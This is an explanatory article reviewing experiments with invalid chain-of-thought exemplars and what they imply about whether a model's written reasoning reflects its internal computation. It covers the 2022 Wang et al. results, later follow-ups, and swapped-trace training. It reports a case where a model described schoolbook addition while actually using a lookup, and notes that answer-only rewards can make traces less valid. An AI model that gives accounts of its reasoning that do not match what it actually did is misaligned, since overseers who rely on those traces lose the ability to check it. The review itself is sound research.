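# What invalid chain-of-thought examples imply about whether a model's stated reasoning reflects its computation

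## The experiments with invalid worked examples

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, a program trained to predict text, to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These written steps are called a chain of thought (CoT). Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022. Their prompts contain a few worked examples, each with a question, some reasoning and an answer, followed by a new question. The model tends to continue in the same way, and its answers to problems that take several steps become much more accurate. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that just telling the model to think step by step, without any examples, can have a similar effect.

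Chain-of-thought (CoT) steps are in ordinary language, so people often read them as an account of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on CoT and found that about 21.7% relied on this interpretation for a central method or safety claim. People debating whether the interpretation is sound often cite a result from late 2022, when Boshi Wang and colleagues found that worked examples with nonsensical reasoning help a model nearly as much as examples with good reasoning. Understanding what this result implies requires distinguishing three things that people tend to conflate when they use the word "reasoning".

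### Exemplar, trace and computation

Suppose a prompt contains a question about how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. Below it, a person has written that 32 + 42 = 74, that 74 − 35 = 39, and that the answer is 39. This worked example is called an *exemplar*. The prompt ends with a new question, about how many rolls a baker has left after starting with 12, baking 20 more and selling 15. The model generates the steps 12 + 20 = 32 and 32 − 15 = 17, then the answer 17. These steps are the *generated trace*. The *computation* is the numerical operations inside the network that produced the steps and the answer. Researchers can read the exemplar and the trace, but they can study the computation only by changing the input and observing the output, or by examining the network's internal activity.

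A trace is *valid* if its steps support its conclusion. This depends only on the text, so anyone who can do the arithmetic can check the baker's trace. A trace is *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that produced the model's answer. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to be a correct "causal abstraction" of the computation, meaning a simplified account that gets the important causes right but need not list every internal operation.

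A trace can have either property without the other. Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. As Barez and colleagues recount the case, the network combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table, including a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is perfectly valid, but the description left out the lookup. (The model gave this account after its answer, so it is not strictly a chain of thought, though the mismatch is of the same kind.)

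In the reverse case, a model could really add column by column but drop the carry. It might write that 6 + 9 = 15, so it puts down 5, that 3 + 5 = 8, and that the answer is 85. This trace would be invalid but faithful, because the model did what it wrote. Barez and colleagues say that faithfulness does not strictly require sound reasoning, because a model can itself reason badly. They are not quite consistent, since they also list soundness among four criteria that they call jointly necessary. The definition used above does not require soundness.

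### The 2022 experiment

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) investigated which features of the worked examples make chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting effective. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. They tested it on 800 random questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and on all 125 questions in Bamboogle, a set of factual questions that require combining separate facts. They chose these datasets because CoT prompting was already known to improve performance on them substantially.

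The prompts contained eight examples for arithmetic and four for factual questions, lightly edited from published ones. In the baseline condition, the examples gave only questions and answers. A second condition added valid reasoning. For the third, the authors rewrote the reasoning in every example by hand so that it no longer led to the answer. They kept the opening lines that restate facts from the question and changed nearly everything after them.

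The rewritten Leah exemplar still begins with Leah's 32 chocolates and her sister's 42. It then computes 42 − 32 = 10, which is correctly how many more the sister had but doesn't help solve the problem. It adds the 35 eaten chocolates to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to get 39. This is the correct answer, but the steps before it don't support it.

The rewriting kept much of the original exemplars. The exemplar about Leah and her chocolates still describes the same situation and uses the numbers in the question. All nineteen equations in the eight invalid arithmetic exemplars are correct as arithmetic, but the choice of operation is wrong. Seven of the eight exemplars also end in the right answer. The exception, about lost golf balls, ends in 37 instead of 33.

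The factual exemplars isolate the effect of reasoning less well, because two of the four also end in a wrong answer. In one, the question is how the founder of the fashion label Versus died. Gianni Versace was shot, but the invalid exemplar gives 2009 as the year the label began, moves to Michael Jackson's death that year, and answers "intoxication". The other gives the wrong man as the longer-lived of two. The invalid condition on Bamboogle therefore changed some answers as well as the reasoning, so a drop in score there may not come from the reasoning alone.

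### How much of the benefit remained

On GSM8K, the model answered 15.4% of the questions correctly when the examples in the prompt had no reasoning, 48.5% when they had valid reasoning, and 39.5% when they had invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues wrote in their abstract, published in July 2023 in the proceedings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, that invalid reasoning can achieve "over 80-90% of the performance" of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K the figure is 39.5 / 48.5, or 81%.

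That ratio is generous to the invalid exemplars, because it credits them with points that the model would have scored without any reasoning in the prompt. A stricter measure is the *retained gain*, the share of the improvement from valid exemplars that remains with invalid ones:

(invalid − no reasoning) / (valid − no reasoning) = (39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) ≈ 73%

Replacing the valid reasoning with invalid reasoning therefore removed a little over a quarter of the benefit. Wang and colleagues also ran the three conditions on text-davinci-003, OpenAI's improved successor, and on Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on many tasks, including these two kinds of problem with worked steps. The retained gains in the table are calculated from the scores in the paper. The Bamboogle scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers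 that overlap with the right one.

| Model | Test | No reasoning | Valid | Invalid | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 73% |
| text-davinci-002 | Bamboogle | 20.6 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | GSM8K | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 92% |
| text-davinci-003 | Bamboogle | 25.1 | 59.5 | 56.4 | 91% |
| PaLM | GSM8K | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 76% |
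| PaLM | Bamboogle | 31.0 | 54.8 | 46.1 | 63% |
| Flan-PaLM | GSM8K | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | no loss |
| Flan-PaLM | Bamboogle | 36.5 | 56.9 | 52.8 | 80% |

The share of the gain that remains varies widely, from 63% to all of it. The main finding holds under the stricter measure because most of the gain remains in every row, but "almost as good" fairly describes only the results for text-davinci-003 and for Flan-PaLM on arithmetic.

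Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that there is "a low chance for any systematic difference" between the two conditions. Their own counts tell against this, at least for accuracy. On 196 of the 800 GSM8K questions, one prompt led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. The invalid exemplars won 62 of these, which the authors offer as evidence that validity has no strong connection with quality. But then the valid exemplars won the other 134. If the two prompts were equally good, the split should look like 196 tosses of a fair coin, with about 98 on each side and a standard deviation of 7. A result of 134 lies about five standard deviations out, and chance would produce a split that lopsided less than once in a million trials. On Bamboogle the split was 14 to 6, which chance could easily produce. (These too are calculations from the paper's figures.)

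The coin-toss comparison shows only that these two prompts differ. Each test used just one set of invalid exemplars, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the score would change with a different set, or how much the one wrong golf-ball answer contributed.

Their claim holds up better for the kinds of mistakes the model made. They read 20 GSM8K questions that only the valid prompt got right and 20 that only the invalid prompt got right, and sorted the errors. Calculation errors made up 20% in both groups, missing steps 35% and 25%, and misunderstandings of the question 45% and 55%. With 20 cases in each group, these are close to identical. The drop in accuracy was also about the same for short problems as for long ones. The invalid examples seem to have made the model fail somewhat more often, but in the same ways it already did.

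### What the model wrote

The most important result for the later argument is that a model shown eight bad arguments mostly did not produce another. Wang and colleagues found its traces hard to tell apart from those written under valid exemplars. When the final answer was right, the trace almost always reached it by valid steps, unlike those in the prompt.

The paper gives no count for "almost all", but two other measurements support it. The first scores how many of the necessary intermediate results, such as the 32 rolls in the baker's problem, appear in the trace. With invalid examples, this score fell only from 43.9 to 39.8 on GSM8K and from 45.2 to 44.4 on Bamboogle. The researchers also checked 20 random traces in each condition and found that whenever an intermediate result was correct, the wording around it was correct too.

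The invalid reasoning was in the exemplars, which people had written, while the model's traces that led to correct answers were largely valid. The experiments did not measure the model's computation or test whether altering a trace would change its answer. The same paper also tested exemplars with the steps out of order or with material unrelated to the question. On text-davinci-002, most of these changes reduced performance much more than invalid logic did.

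### Follow-ups from 2023

Critics objected that the evidence came from a few fairly easy tasks. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, ran the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They gave the model three exemplars per task, all with correct final answers. One invalid exemplar, from a Boolean logic task, reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives.

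Averaged over the tasks, valid exemplars did best, with invalid ones close behind and answer-only exemplars last. Schaeffer and colleagues chart these averages without printing the numbers, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the gain over answer-only exemplars the invalid ones retained. Results varied a great deal between tasks, and no type of prompt was best on every task. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the invalid prompts as "completely illogical", which is too strong for the Boolean exemplar, because it starts with the correct rules for evaluating Boolean expressions and ends with a correct step, with nonsense in between.

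While preparing the prompts, they also found errors in three that Mirac Suzgun and colleagues had published in 2022 as valid exemplars. In one, −41 × −3 changes to −61 × −3 partway through a line, but the answer is still given as 123, which is correct only for the original product. Another gives the wrong coordinates for a walker. The third error appears to be only a misspelt name. Suzgun's group confirmed all three. The first two, at least, show that researchers had been getting good results from partly invalid exemplars without noticing.

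The study's main limitation is that it tested only one model, OpenAI's Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained heavily on computer code. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to limited resources, and they chose Codex because it had gained more from CoT prompting than the alternatives.

An appendix to *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) reports a small test of invalid exemplars on newer models. The paper studies whether models keep their correct answers when a simulated user argues against them. Wang, Yue and Sun had used exemplars to get the initial answers, and to check that these had not taught the models anything, they reran GSM8K with the invalid exemplars from 2022. ChatGPT scored 77.3% with valid exemplars and 79.2% with invalid ones, and GPT-4 scored 89.8% and 89.5%. On PrOntoQA, a test of formal deduction, ChatGPT went from 76.8% to 74.3%. The differences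 are small, with one score rising and two falling.

This check has no condition without reasoning, so it can't measure how much of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting remains when the examples are invalid. Such a condition would have been hard to arrange, because Wang, Yue and Sun noticed that ChatGPT often wrote out its steps without being asked to. If a model reasons step by step by default, a good score with invalid examples may mean only that the examples had no effect.

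### Later models

These experiments were run in 2022 and 2023, and the newest model they tested, GPT-4, dates from early 2023. Nobody appears to have rerun the original examples on the leading models of late 2026. The closest repetitions, whose results complicate the original findings, use either GPT-3.5 or mid-sized models with downloadable weights.

By contrast, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) found that inaccurate steps can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, they inserted such steps into exemplars and left the questions and answers correct. On base-9 addition, GPT-3.5 scored 46.4% with three clean exemplars and 13.1% on average with corrupted ones. With the heaviest corruption, six bad steps added to eight good ones, it scored 6.0%. On a task of translating commands into action sequences, accuracy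 fell much less, from 32.7% to 26.0%. Base-9 addition is far less familiar than grade-school word problems, and the inserted steps were often base-10 sums, which are especially likely to cause errors in it. The 2022 finding therefore does not extend to every task or every way of corrupting an exemplar.

The number of exemplars matters as well. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families on GSM8K exemplars in which they had swapped plus with minus and times with divide but kept the final answers. If they also left the intermediate results unchanged, the swaps made the equations false, which Wang's group had avoided. Four or five invalid exemplars had minimal effect, in line with the earlier work, but 40 halved accuracy on both GSM8K and a test of date calculations. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on a coin-flipping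 task with only two possible answers.

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found a similar but much weaker pattern in Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering. They replaced the reasoning in every geometry exemplar with the reasoning from the first one, so nearly every exemplar had reasoning from a different problem. With 16 exemplars, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.62% either way, and the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the mismatched reasoning. With 128 exemplars, the mismatched reasoning lowered their scores by 1.25 and 2.51 points. Chung and colleagues call these drops clear and take them as evidence that the models absorb procedures from the exemplars. But the geometry test has 479 questions, so the drops amount to 6 and 12 questions, which is weak support for the claim.

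For many current models, valid exemplars may add little accuracy for invalid ones to retain. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that valid exemplars added almost nothing to the mathematical accuracy of Qwen2.5 models already instructed to reason step by step, though older models such as LLaMA2-7B still benefited. Replacing half of the text in the exemplars with "XXX", or shuffling all the words, did little harm to the Qwen models in most settings. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports much the same for examples that the models had written themselves, with marginal gains for a Qwen model and none for Mathstral, a mathematics model. When valid exemplars bring no improvement, the denominator of the retained gain is close to zero, so the measure is meaningless, and it is unsurprising that invalid exemplars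 do no harm.

The same calculation also appears in work on training, where the examples change the model itself. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares models fine-tuned only on incorrect reasoning traces with models fine-tuned only on correct ones. On mathematics, the models trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the raw accuracy of those trained on correct traces and retained 94.7% of the gain.

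## The reading that examples convey format and the model already knows how to reason

Wang and colleagues interpreted their own result as being about where a model's skill comes from. They argued that text-davinci-002 could already solve multi-step problems before it saw the prompt, and that the exemplars mainly showed it what kind of output to produce. Their argument has four steps:

1. Replacing the valid reasoning in exemplars with invalid reasoning costs little accuracy.
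2. A model shown invalid reasoning still mostly writes valid reasoning.
3. It therefore did not learn to reason validly from the exemplars.
4. So the skill came from earlier training, and the exemplars *elicit* it, meaning that they get the model to use an ability it already has.

The first two steps are experimental findings, though on GSM8K the invalid exemplars lost about a quarter of the benefit of valid ones. The third step is sound for the invalid prompts, because a model can't pick up a valid method from examples that don't contain one. It is weaker for ordinary prompts, because the valid exemplars scored nine points higher. Either the valid exemplars taught the model a little or the invalid ones misled it a little, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

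The fourth step is that a skill missing from the prompt must come from training, because prompting doesn't change a model's weights. Wang and colleagues credit pretraining, the first and longest phase, in which a model learns to predict text. But text-davinci-002 had also been instruction-tuned, and they note in a footnote that the original GPT-3, which hadn't been, gained little from chain-of-thought prompting. PaLM wasn't instruction-tuned either, but it gained 22 points on GSM8K, so pretraining alone can be enough.

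### Earlier work on what examples contribute

The idea came from research on simpler tasks, in which the model chooses an answer from a few options. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models sixteen examples, such as sentences labelled by sentiment, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, this typically lowered average scores by 0 to 5 points. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points for most models, and removing the pairing of inputs with labels eliminated the benefit of having examples.

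Min and colleagues concluded that their models mostly didn't learn the rule connecting inputs to labels from the prompt, but did adapt to the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout. Whether the models learned from the prompt therefore depends on whether that adaptation counts as learning. There were exceptions to the average results, including a drop of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial phrases. They also cite a later study by Kim and colleagues, who found that reversing labels lowers performance substantially. Unlike random labels, reversed labels follow a rule that a model could learn. The invalid exemplars of Wang's group are more like random labels, because each one goes wrong in a different way and there is no consistent bad method to copy.

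Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, extended this approach to chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 10.1% with answer-only exemplars and 27.4% with exemplars that included ordinary reasoning. When they replaced the numbers in the exemplars with Greek letters, so that a boy started with α toys and received β from each parent, the model still scored 25.7%. They concluded that the steps may not mainly teach the model how to solve a task. But the Greek-letter exemplars still show which quantities to add, so a model could learn the method from them. The result shows only that the exemplars don't need specific numbers. The model's score of 24.4% with false equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, is better evidence for their conclusion.

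### What "format" has to include

If exemplars only conveyed layout, any text with short steps followed by an answer should work. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking valid exemplars and removing either their *relevance* or their *coherence*. Reasoning is relevant if it is about the question asked, and coherent if no step depends on a later one.

In the irrelevant version of the chocolates exemplar, the question is still about Leah and her sister, but the reasoning is about Patricia, who wants to donate 19 inches of hair and have 31 left. She needs 50 inches, has 29, and must grow 21 more. The incoherent version scrambles the order of the original words and numbers. The sisters eat 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates before the text mentions how many they had, and then Leah starts with 74 − 35 = 39.

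The table gives GSM8K accuracy, in percent, for each kind of exemplar.

| Reasoning in the exemplars | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Incoherent | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

text-davinci-002 scored lower with irrelevant reasoning in its examples than with no reasoning at all. Patricia's calculation is valid but belongs to a different problem, and examples like it lowered the score far more than invalid reasoning about the right problem did. Part of the drop may come from the answers, because changing the numbers also changed the answer about the chocolates from 39 to 21. When Wang and colleagues made only the words irrelevant and kept the right numbers and answer, the model scored 32.8%,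 still well below the 48.5% for valid examples.

The model's traces help explain the scores. Wang and colleagues read 20 traces written after irrelevant exemplars and found that 15 were also irrelevant, often drifting to stock subjects such as cats and dogs. When they scrambled only the wording of the exemplars, 14 of 20 traces came out scrambled too. So the model copied irrelevance and disorder from the exemplars, but it mostly didn't copy bad logic. "Format" in this reading therefore has to include staying on the question and putting steps in order, as well as layout. The exemplars seem to have influenced all three, which together make up much of what people ordinarily mean by knowing how to present an argument.

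### Flan-PaLM and the role of prior training

Flan-PaLM provides the best evidence for the fourth step, because its extra training had covered both kinds of problem. Irrelevant exemplars reduced PaLM's score from 37.0% to 16.4%, but Flan-PaLM scored about 64% on GSM8K regardless of the reasoning in its exemplars. On Bamboogle, the changes lowered its score by 3 to 8 points, which Wang and colleagues do not consider significant.

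Flan-PaLM still needed some reasoning in the prompt, since it scored only 21.8% with answer-only exemplars. A calculation about Patricia's hair was enough to elicit written steps, and the model already knew from training how to reason through them. The comparison with PaLM isn't fully controlled, though, because the extra training may also have made Flan-PaLM better at sticking to the final question in a prompt, regardless of what it knew about arithmetic.

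Wang and colleagues caution that their findings don't show that models can't learn to reason from examples. The models could already do the tasks, so they had little left to learn, and the paper recommends testing on tasks where models have less prior knowledge. They also caution that ignoring invalid exemplars may be a failure. If the task is to continue the pattern in the prompt, a model that gives a valid argument after eight invalid ones has not done the task, and it might also ignore unusual information that matters.

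The second caution depends on whether the exemplars specify a task. Eight arguments, each flawed in a different way, give a model little guidance on what a ninth should look like. A consistent error would be a fairer test, and Yang and colleagues came close to one by swapping plus and minus signs. Accuracy fell further as they added exemplars, as one would expect if the models were gradually picking up the swap, but lower accuracy alone doesn't prove that they were.

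### Evidence that the content matters

Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) corrupted exemplars in a different way around the same time as Wang's group and got a very different result. In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, they kept the method but made the arithmetic wrong. Their version of the chocolates exemplar has 32 + 42 = 62, then 62 − 35 = 27, and gives 27 as the answer. On grade-school arithmetic, text-davinci-002 scored 26.5% without explanations, 57.5% with correct ones and 16.5% with corrupted ones. Even leaving the intermediate total blank reduced the score to between 27.5% and 29.5%, barely above the score without explanations.

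This is a more serious problem for the claim that the content of exemplars barely matters than for the claim that models don't learn *how to reason* from them. Ye's corrupted exemplars show the right procedure with false sums, while Wang's show the wrong procedure with true sums. If the model had been learning procedures, Ye's should have worked better. Perhaps the model learned from Ye's exemplars to get sums wrong, or copied their blanks and so had no running total to work from. Their wrong final answers may also have hurt performance. False sums don't always do this much harm, since Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that they lowered PaLM's score by only three points.

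The effect also depends on the task. With corrupted explanations, text-davinci-002 still scored 99.5% at joining the last letters of two words and 100% at tracking coin flips. But when Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh tested whether PaLM could judge the plausibility of sentences about sport, exemplars that assigned activities to the wrong sport reduced its accuracy from 93.7% to 46.0%. PaLM scored 71.1% with exemplars that gave only answers.

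Models may also benefit from seeing good and bad reasoning side by side. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four exemplars, each with a correct explanation followed by one labelled as wrong. They made the wrong explanations automatically by shuffling the numbers in the correct ones. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle. If the model had responded only to the general look of the exemplars, adding a bad explanation to each shouldn't have helped.

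Some of this gain may come from the extra text, because the contrastive prompts contain two explanations per exemplar and Chia and colleagues compared them with prompts that had only one. The contrast may also have partly made up for an ordinary prompt that seems to have been weak. That prompt did worse than answer-only exemplars on three of their seven datasets, and its 69.2% on GSM8K is below the 77.3% that Wang, Yue and Sun got from ChatGPT with ordinary exemplars.

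### What examples do for newer models

Exemplars raised GSM8K scores partly by getting models to end with their answer. Cheng and colleagues noticed that common scoring programs take the last number in a response as the answer, but models prompted without exemplars often put their answer in a box and keep writing. With the scoring corrected, exemplars no longer helped newer models. They still helped older and weaker ones, and layout can't explain that gain. This fits the elicitation reading, but exemplars can also help a model that lacks the skill.

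Base models, which have not yet been tuned to act as assistants, can depend heavily on worked examples. In Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base solved 38.1% of a set of programming problems when given one worked example, and almost none without it. A single example can hardly have taught it to program. Yandex's own model, whose training ended with a stage on reasoning, scored 60.4% without the example and 50.5% with it, though the sampling settings also differed between the two tests. Yandex found that longer reasoning in the examples generally improved scores on a mathematics test, but that on harder problems examples can limit how long a model reasons. Models therefore seem to pick up length as part of the format.

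Even excellent examples can lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 and DeepSeek models high-quality solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, one such example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models often treated the new problem as if it were the old one and copied its steps. When the researchers instead had GPT-4.1 compare the two problems, extract a general lesson and then solve the new one without seeing the old solution, its score rose from 34% to 48%. The examples therefore did contain useful information, which the models had failed to extract on their own.

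Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found a similar problem in models up to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma-4. They added irrelevant details, such as the weight of some marbles, to exemplar problems but kept the solutions correct. These exemplars could substantially reduce accuracy, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. Since invalid exemplars can also improve accuracy, an exemplar's effect on accuracy is a poor guide to whether its reasoning is sound.

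Examples still help leading models on unfamiliar tasks. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra had to name the item two steps along in a network of fruit names without writing out any reasoning. Its accuracy improved substantially with examples and passed 80% with 32 of them.

### What this implies about faithfulness

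The elicitation reading is about where a model's skill came from, and a skill acquired in training could produce either a faithful or an unfaithful trace. In the baker's rolls problem, the model wrote 12 + 20 = 32, then 32 − 15 = 17. It may have used the written 32 to work out the 17, or it may have arrived at 17 internally and written steps that lead there. Either way, the ability could have come from training, and the exemplars could have prompted the model to use it.

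The gain from invalid exemplars suggests that writing out steps helps the model get the right answer, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the content of those steps. To test that, researchers would have to change the 32 in the model's own trace and see whether the 17 changes too.

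## The reading that language models imitate reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same experiments. They argue that written steps can improve a model's answers even when the steps don't form a line of reasoning from the problem to the answer. On their account, a model imitates how reasoning looks, and any match between its words and its computation may be accidental.

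*Chain of Thoughtlessness* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) cites work on invalid exemplars by Schaeffer's group for the claim that the correctness of exemplars has little effect on performance. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, cites Wang's group, which also studied invalid exemplars, as having challenged the idea that models follow the advice in exemplars.

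The second citation is fair, because those exemplars contained invalid reasoning and the models mostly didn't follow it. The models instead wrote mostly valid steps, so they weren't imitating the exemplars' logic. If they were imitating anything, it was worked solutions in their training data. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly suggest that human-sounding traces may imitate "cultural routines" in training data.

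Both groups therefore think exemplars don't teach a procedure, but they disagree about what the model already has. Wang's group thinks it can already reason, while Kambhampati's group suspects it has a stock of familiar patterns. Short arithmetic problems can't settle this, because either would be enough to solve them. Longer problems are a better test, since a general method should still work on them.

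### Stacking blocks

Stechly and colleagues used Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, in which the solver lists the moves that put lettered blocks into a given arrangement. They focused on the easiest kind of problem, where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the stated order. The researchers generated 261 of these problems, with stacks of 3 to 20 blocks.

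Their prompts ranged from general to specific. One just added an instruction to think step by step. The *legality* prompt gave examples in which each move came with a check that the rules allowed it, a format that suits any planning problem. The *rebuilding* prompt showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks. The *stacking* prompt showed only the building stage, with examples of two and three blocks. The table gives the percentage of the 261 problems that each model solved.

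| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General examples, plans only | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Legality | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Rebuilding | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Stacking examples, plans only | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

With the stacking prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 3.8% to 59.3%. The rebuilding prompt gave GPT-4 about 86% of the same gain, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it than with the stacking prompt. These results contradict Stechly and colleagues' claim that only the stacking prompt, the most specific one, came anywhere near such an improvement.

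They also found that accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller, whichever prompt they used. They conclude that the models were matching patterns, because anyone who understood the method could apply it to 20 blocks. But GPT-4's overall score suggests that it didn't fail as soon as the stacks were taller than those in the examples. If the 261 problems are spread fairly evenly across heights, it must have solved many with far more than three blocks. It seems to have picked up a method that it could apply to taller stacks, but not reliably.

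Small errors that add up over a long solution could also explain the decline. Stechly and colleagues tested this idea on another task, simplifying long arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. GPT-4-Turbo got all 118 possible one-digit calculations right but still failed on long expressions, so they rejected this explanation. But they checked only the calculations. At each step the model must also find the innermost bracket and copy the rest of the expression, and mistakes there could still add up.

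These scores are for models from 2023 and early 2024, so they are evidence about what exemplars contributed then, but not about how well the leading models of late 2026 can plan.

The results count against the view that exemplars convey only format. The legality and rebuilding prompts both contain valid, relevant steps in a sensible order, but GPT-4 scored 6.9% with the legality prompt, which covers only why each move is allowed, and 51.3% with the rebuilding prompt, which also covers how to choose it. The results also count against a pure elicitation account, because telling GPT-4 to think step by step barely helped. GPT-4 may have had the necessary abilities, but it needed the method in the prompt to use them on this task.

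### A second test of incorrect exemplars

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo with incorrect exemplars, and reported the scores in one row of a table without discussing them. On tracking coin flips, it scored 98.9% with correct exemplars and 96.8% with incorrect ones. On joining the last letters of several words, it scored 51.1% with correct exemplars and 48.2% with incorrect ones. Without exemplars or an instruction to reason, it scored 56.4% on coin flips and 10.0% on joining letters, so the incorrect exemplars seem to have provided nearly all of the benefit of correct ones.

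But the instruction to think step by step, without examples, gave 95.7% and 52.5%. Correct examples added almost nothing to that, so the test shows little about what models learn from examples.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers made the exemplars, so it is also unclear what was wrong with them. Its appendix prints one coin-flip prompt with worked steps. In two of the three examples, the steps correctly conclude that the answer is "no", but the answer line gives "yes". If this is the incorrect version, it has valid reasoning and wrong answers, roughly the reverse of the arithmetic exemplars from Wang's group. If it is the ordinary version, the supposedly correct exemplars contained errors.

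### Training on swapped traces

The group's most striking evidence comes from training, which, unlike prompting, can create new habits. Models prompted with invalid examples mostly wrote valid reasoning traces, but models trained on reasoning from other problems always wrote invalid ones.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a log, or trace, of the A\* search algorithm exploring it, and a correct path. A\* repeatedly picks the most promising cell, judged by the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left, and adds that cell's neighbours to a list of cells to explore. The rules are exact, so a program can check every line of a trace.

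For comparison, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes but kept the paths correct. On new mazes of the same type, the model trained on shuffled traces found a valid path 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained on paths alone. In a second pair of models, trained on a different type of maze, the one trained on shuffled traces scored 95.4% on unfamiliar cave-like mazes, and the one trained on correct traces scored 62.1%.

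A log of a search through a different maze can hardly describe how the model solved this one. So a trace can accompany correct answers, and even help a model learn to produce them, without describing how the model reached them.

When the researchers swapped the traces in only part of the training set, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the proportion of swapped traces rose. They suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. Perhaps a model can learn either to use its trace or to ignore it, but has trouble when the trace is only sometimes about the right maze.

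They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths and ignored the traces. One model that had learned from correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on the type of maze it was trained on, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the other model that had learned from correct traces, validity rose slightly on familiar mazes. Rewarding only answers can make traces less valid, but it doesn't always.

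An appendix repeats the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, and the results are much less favourable to the group's argument. On the standard mazes, the model solved 99.7% after training on paths alone, 100% after training on correct traces and 98.0% after training on swapped ones. On an unfamiliar type with long corridors, the scores were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6% respectively, so correct traces helped a great deal and swapped ones didn't help at all. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the main experiment, citing the improvement over the model's 1.3% before this training, but training on paths alone produced that improvement too.

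### Why harder problems gave a different result

In September 2026, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, extended the swapping experiment to grade-school mathematics in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, such as calculating the number of organs in a salt marsh from facts about its manatees. Each step of a trace defines one quantity and calculates it from earlier ones, so a program can check whether the step used the right inputs.

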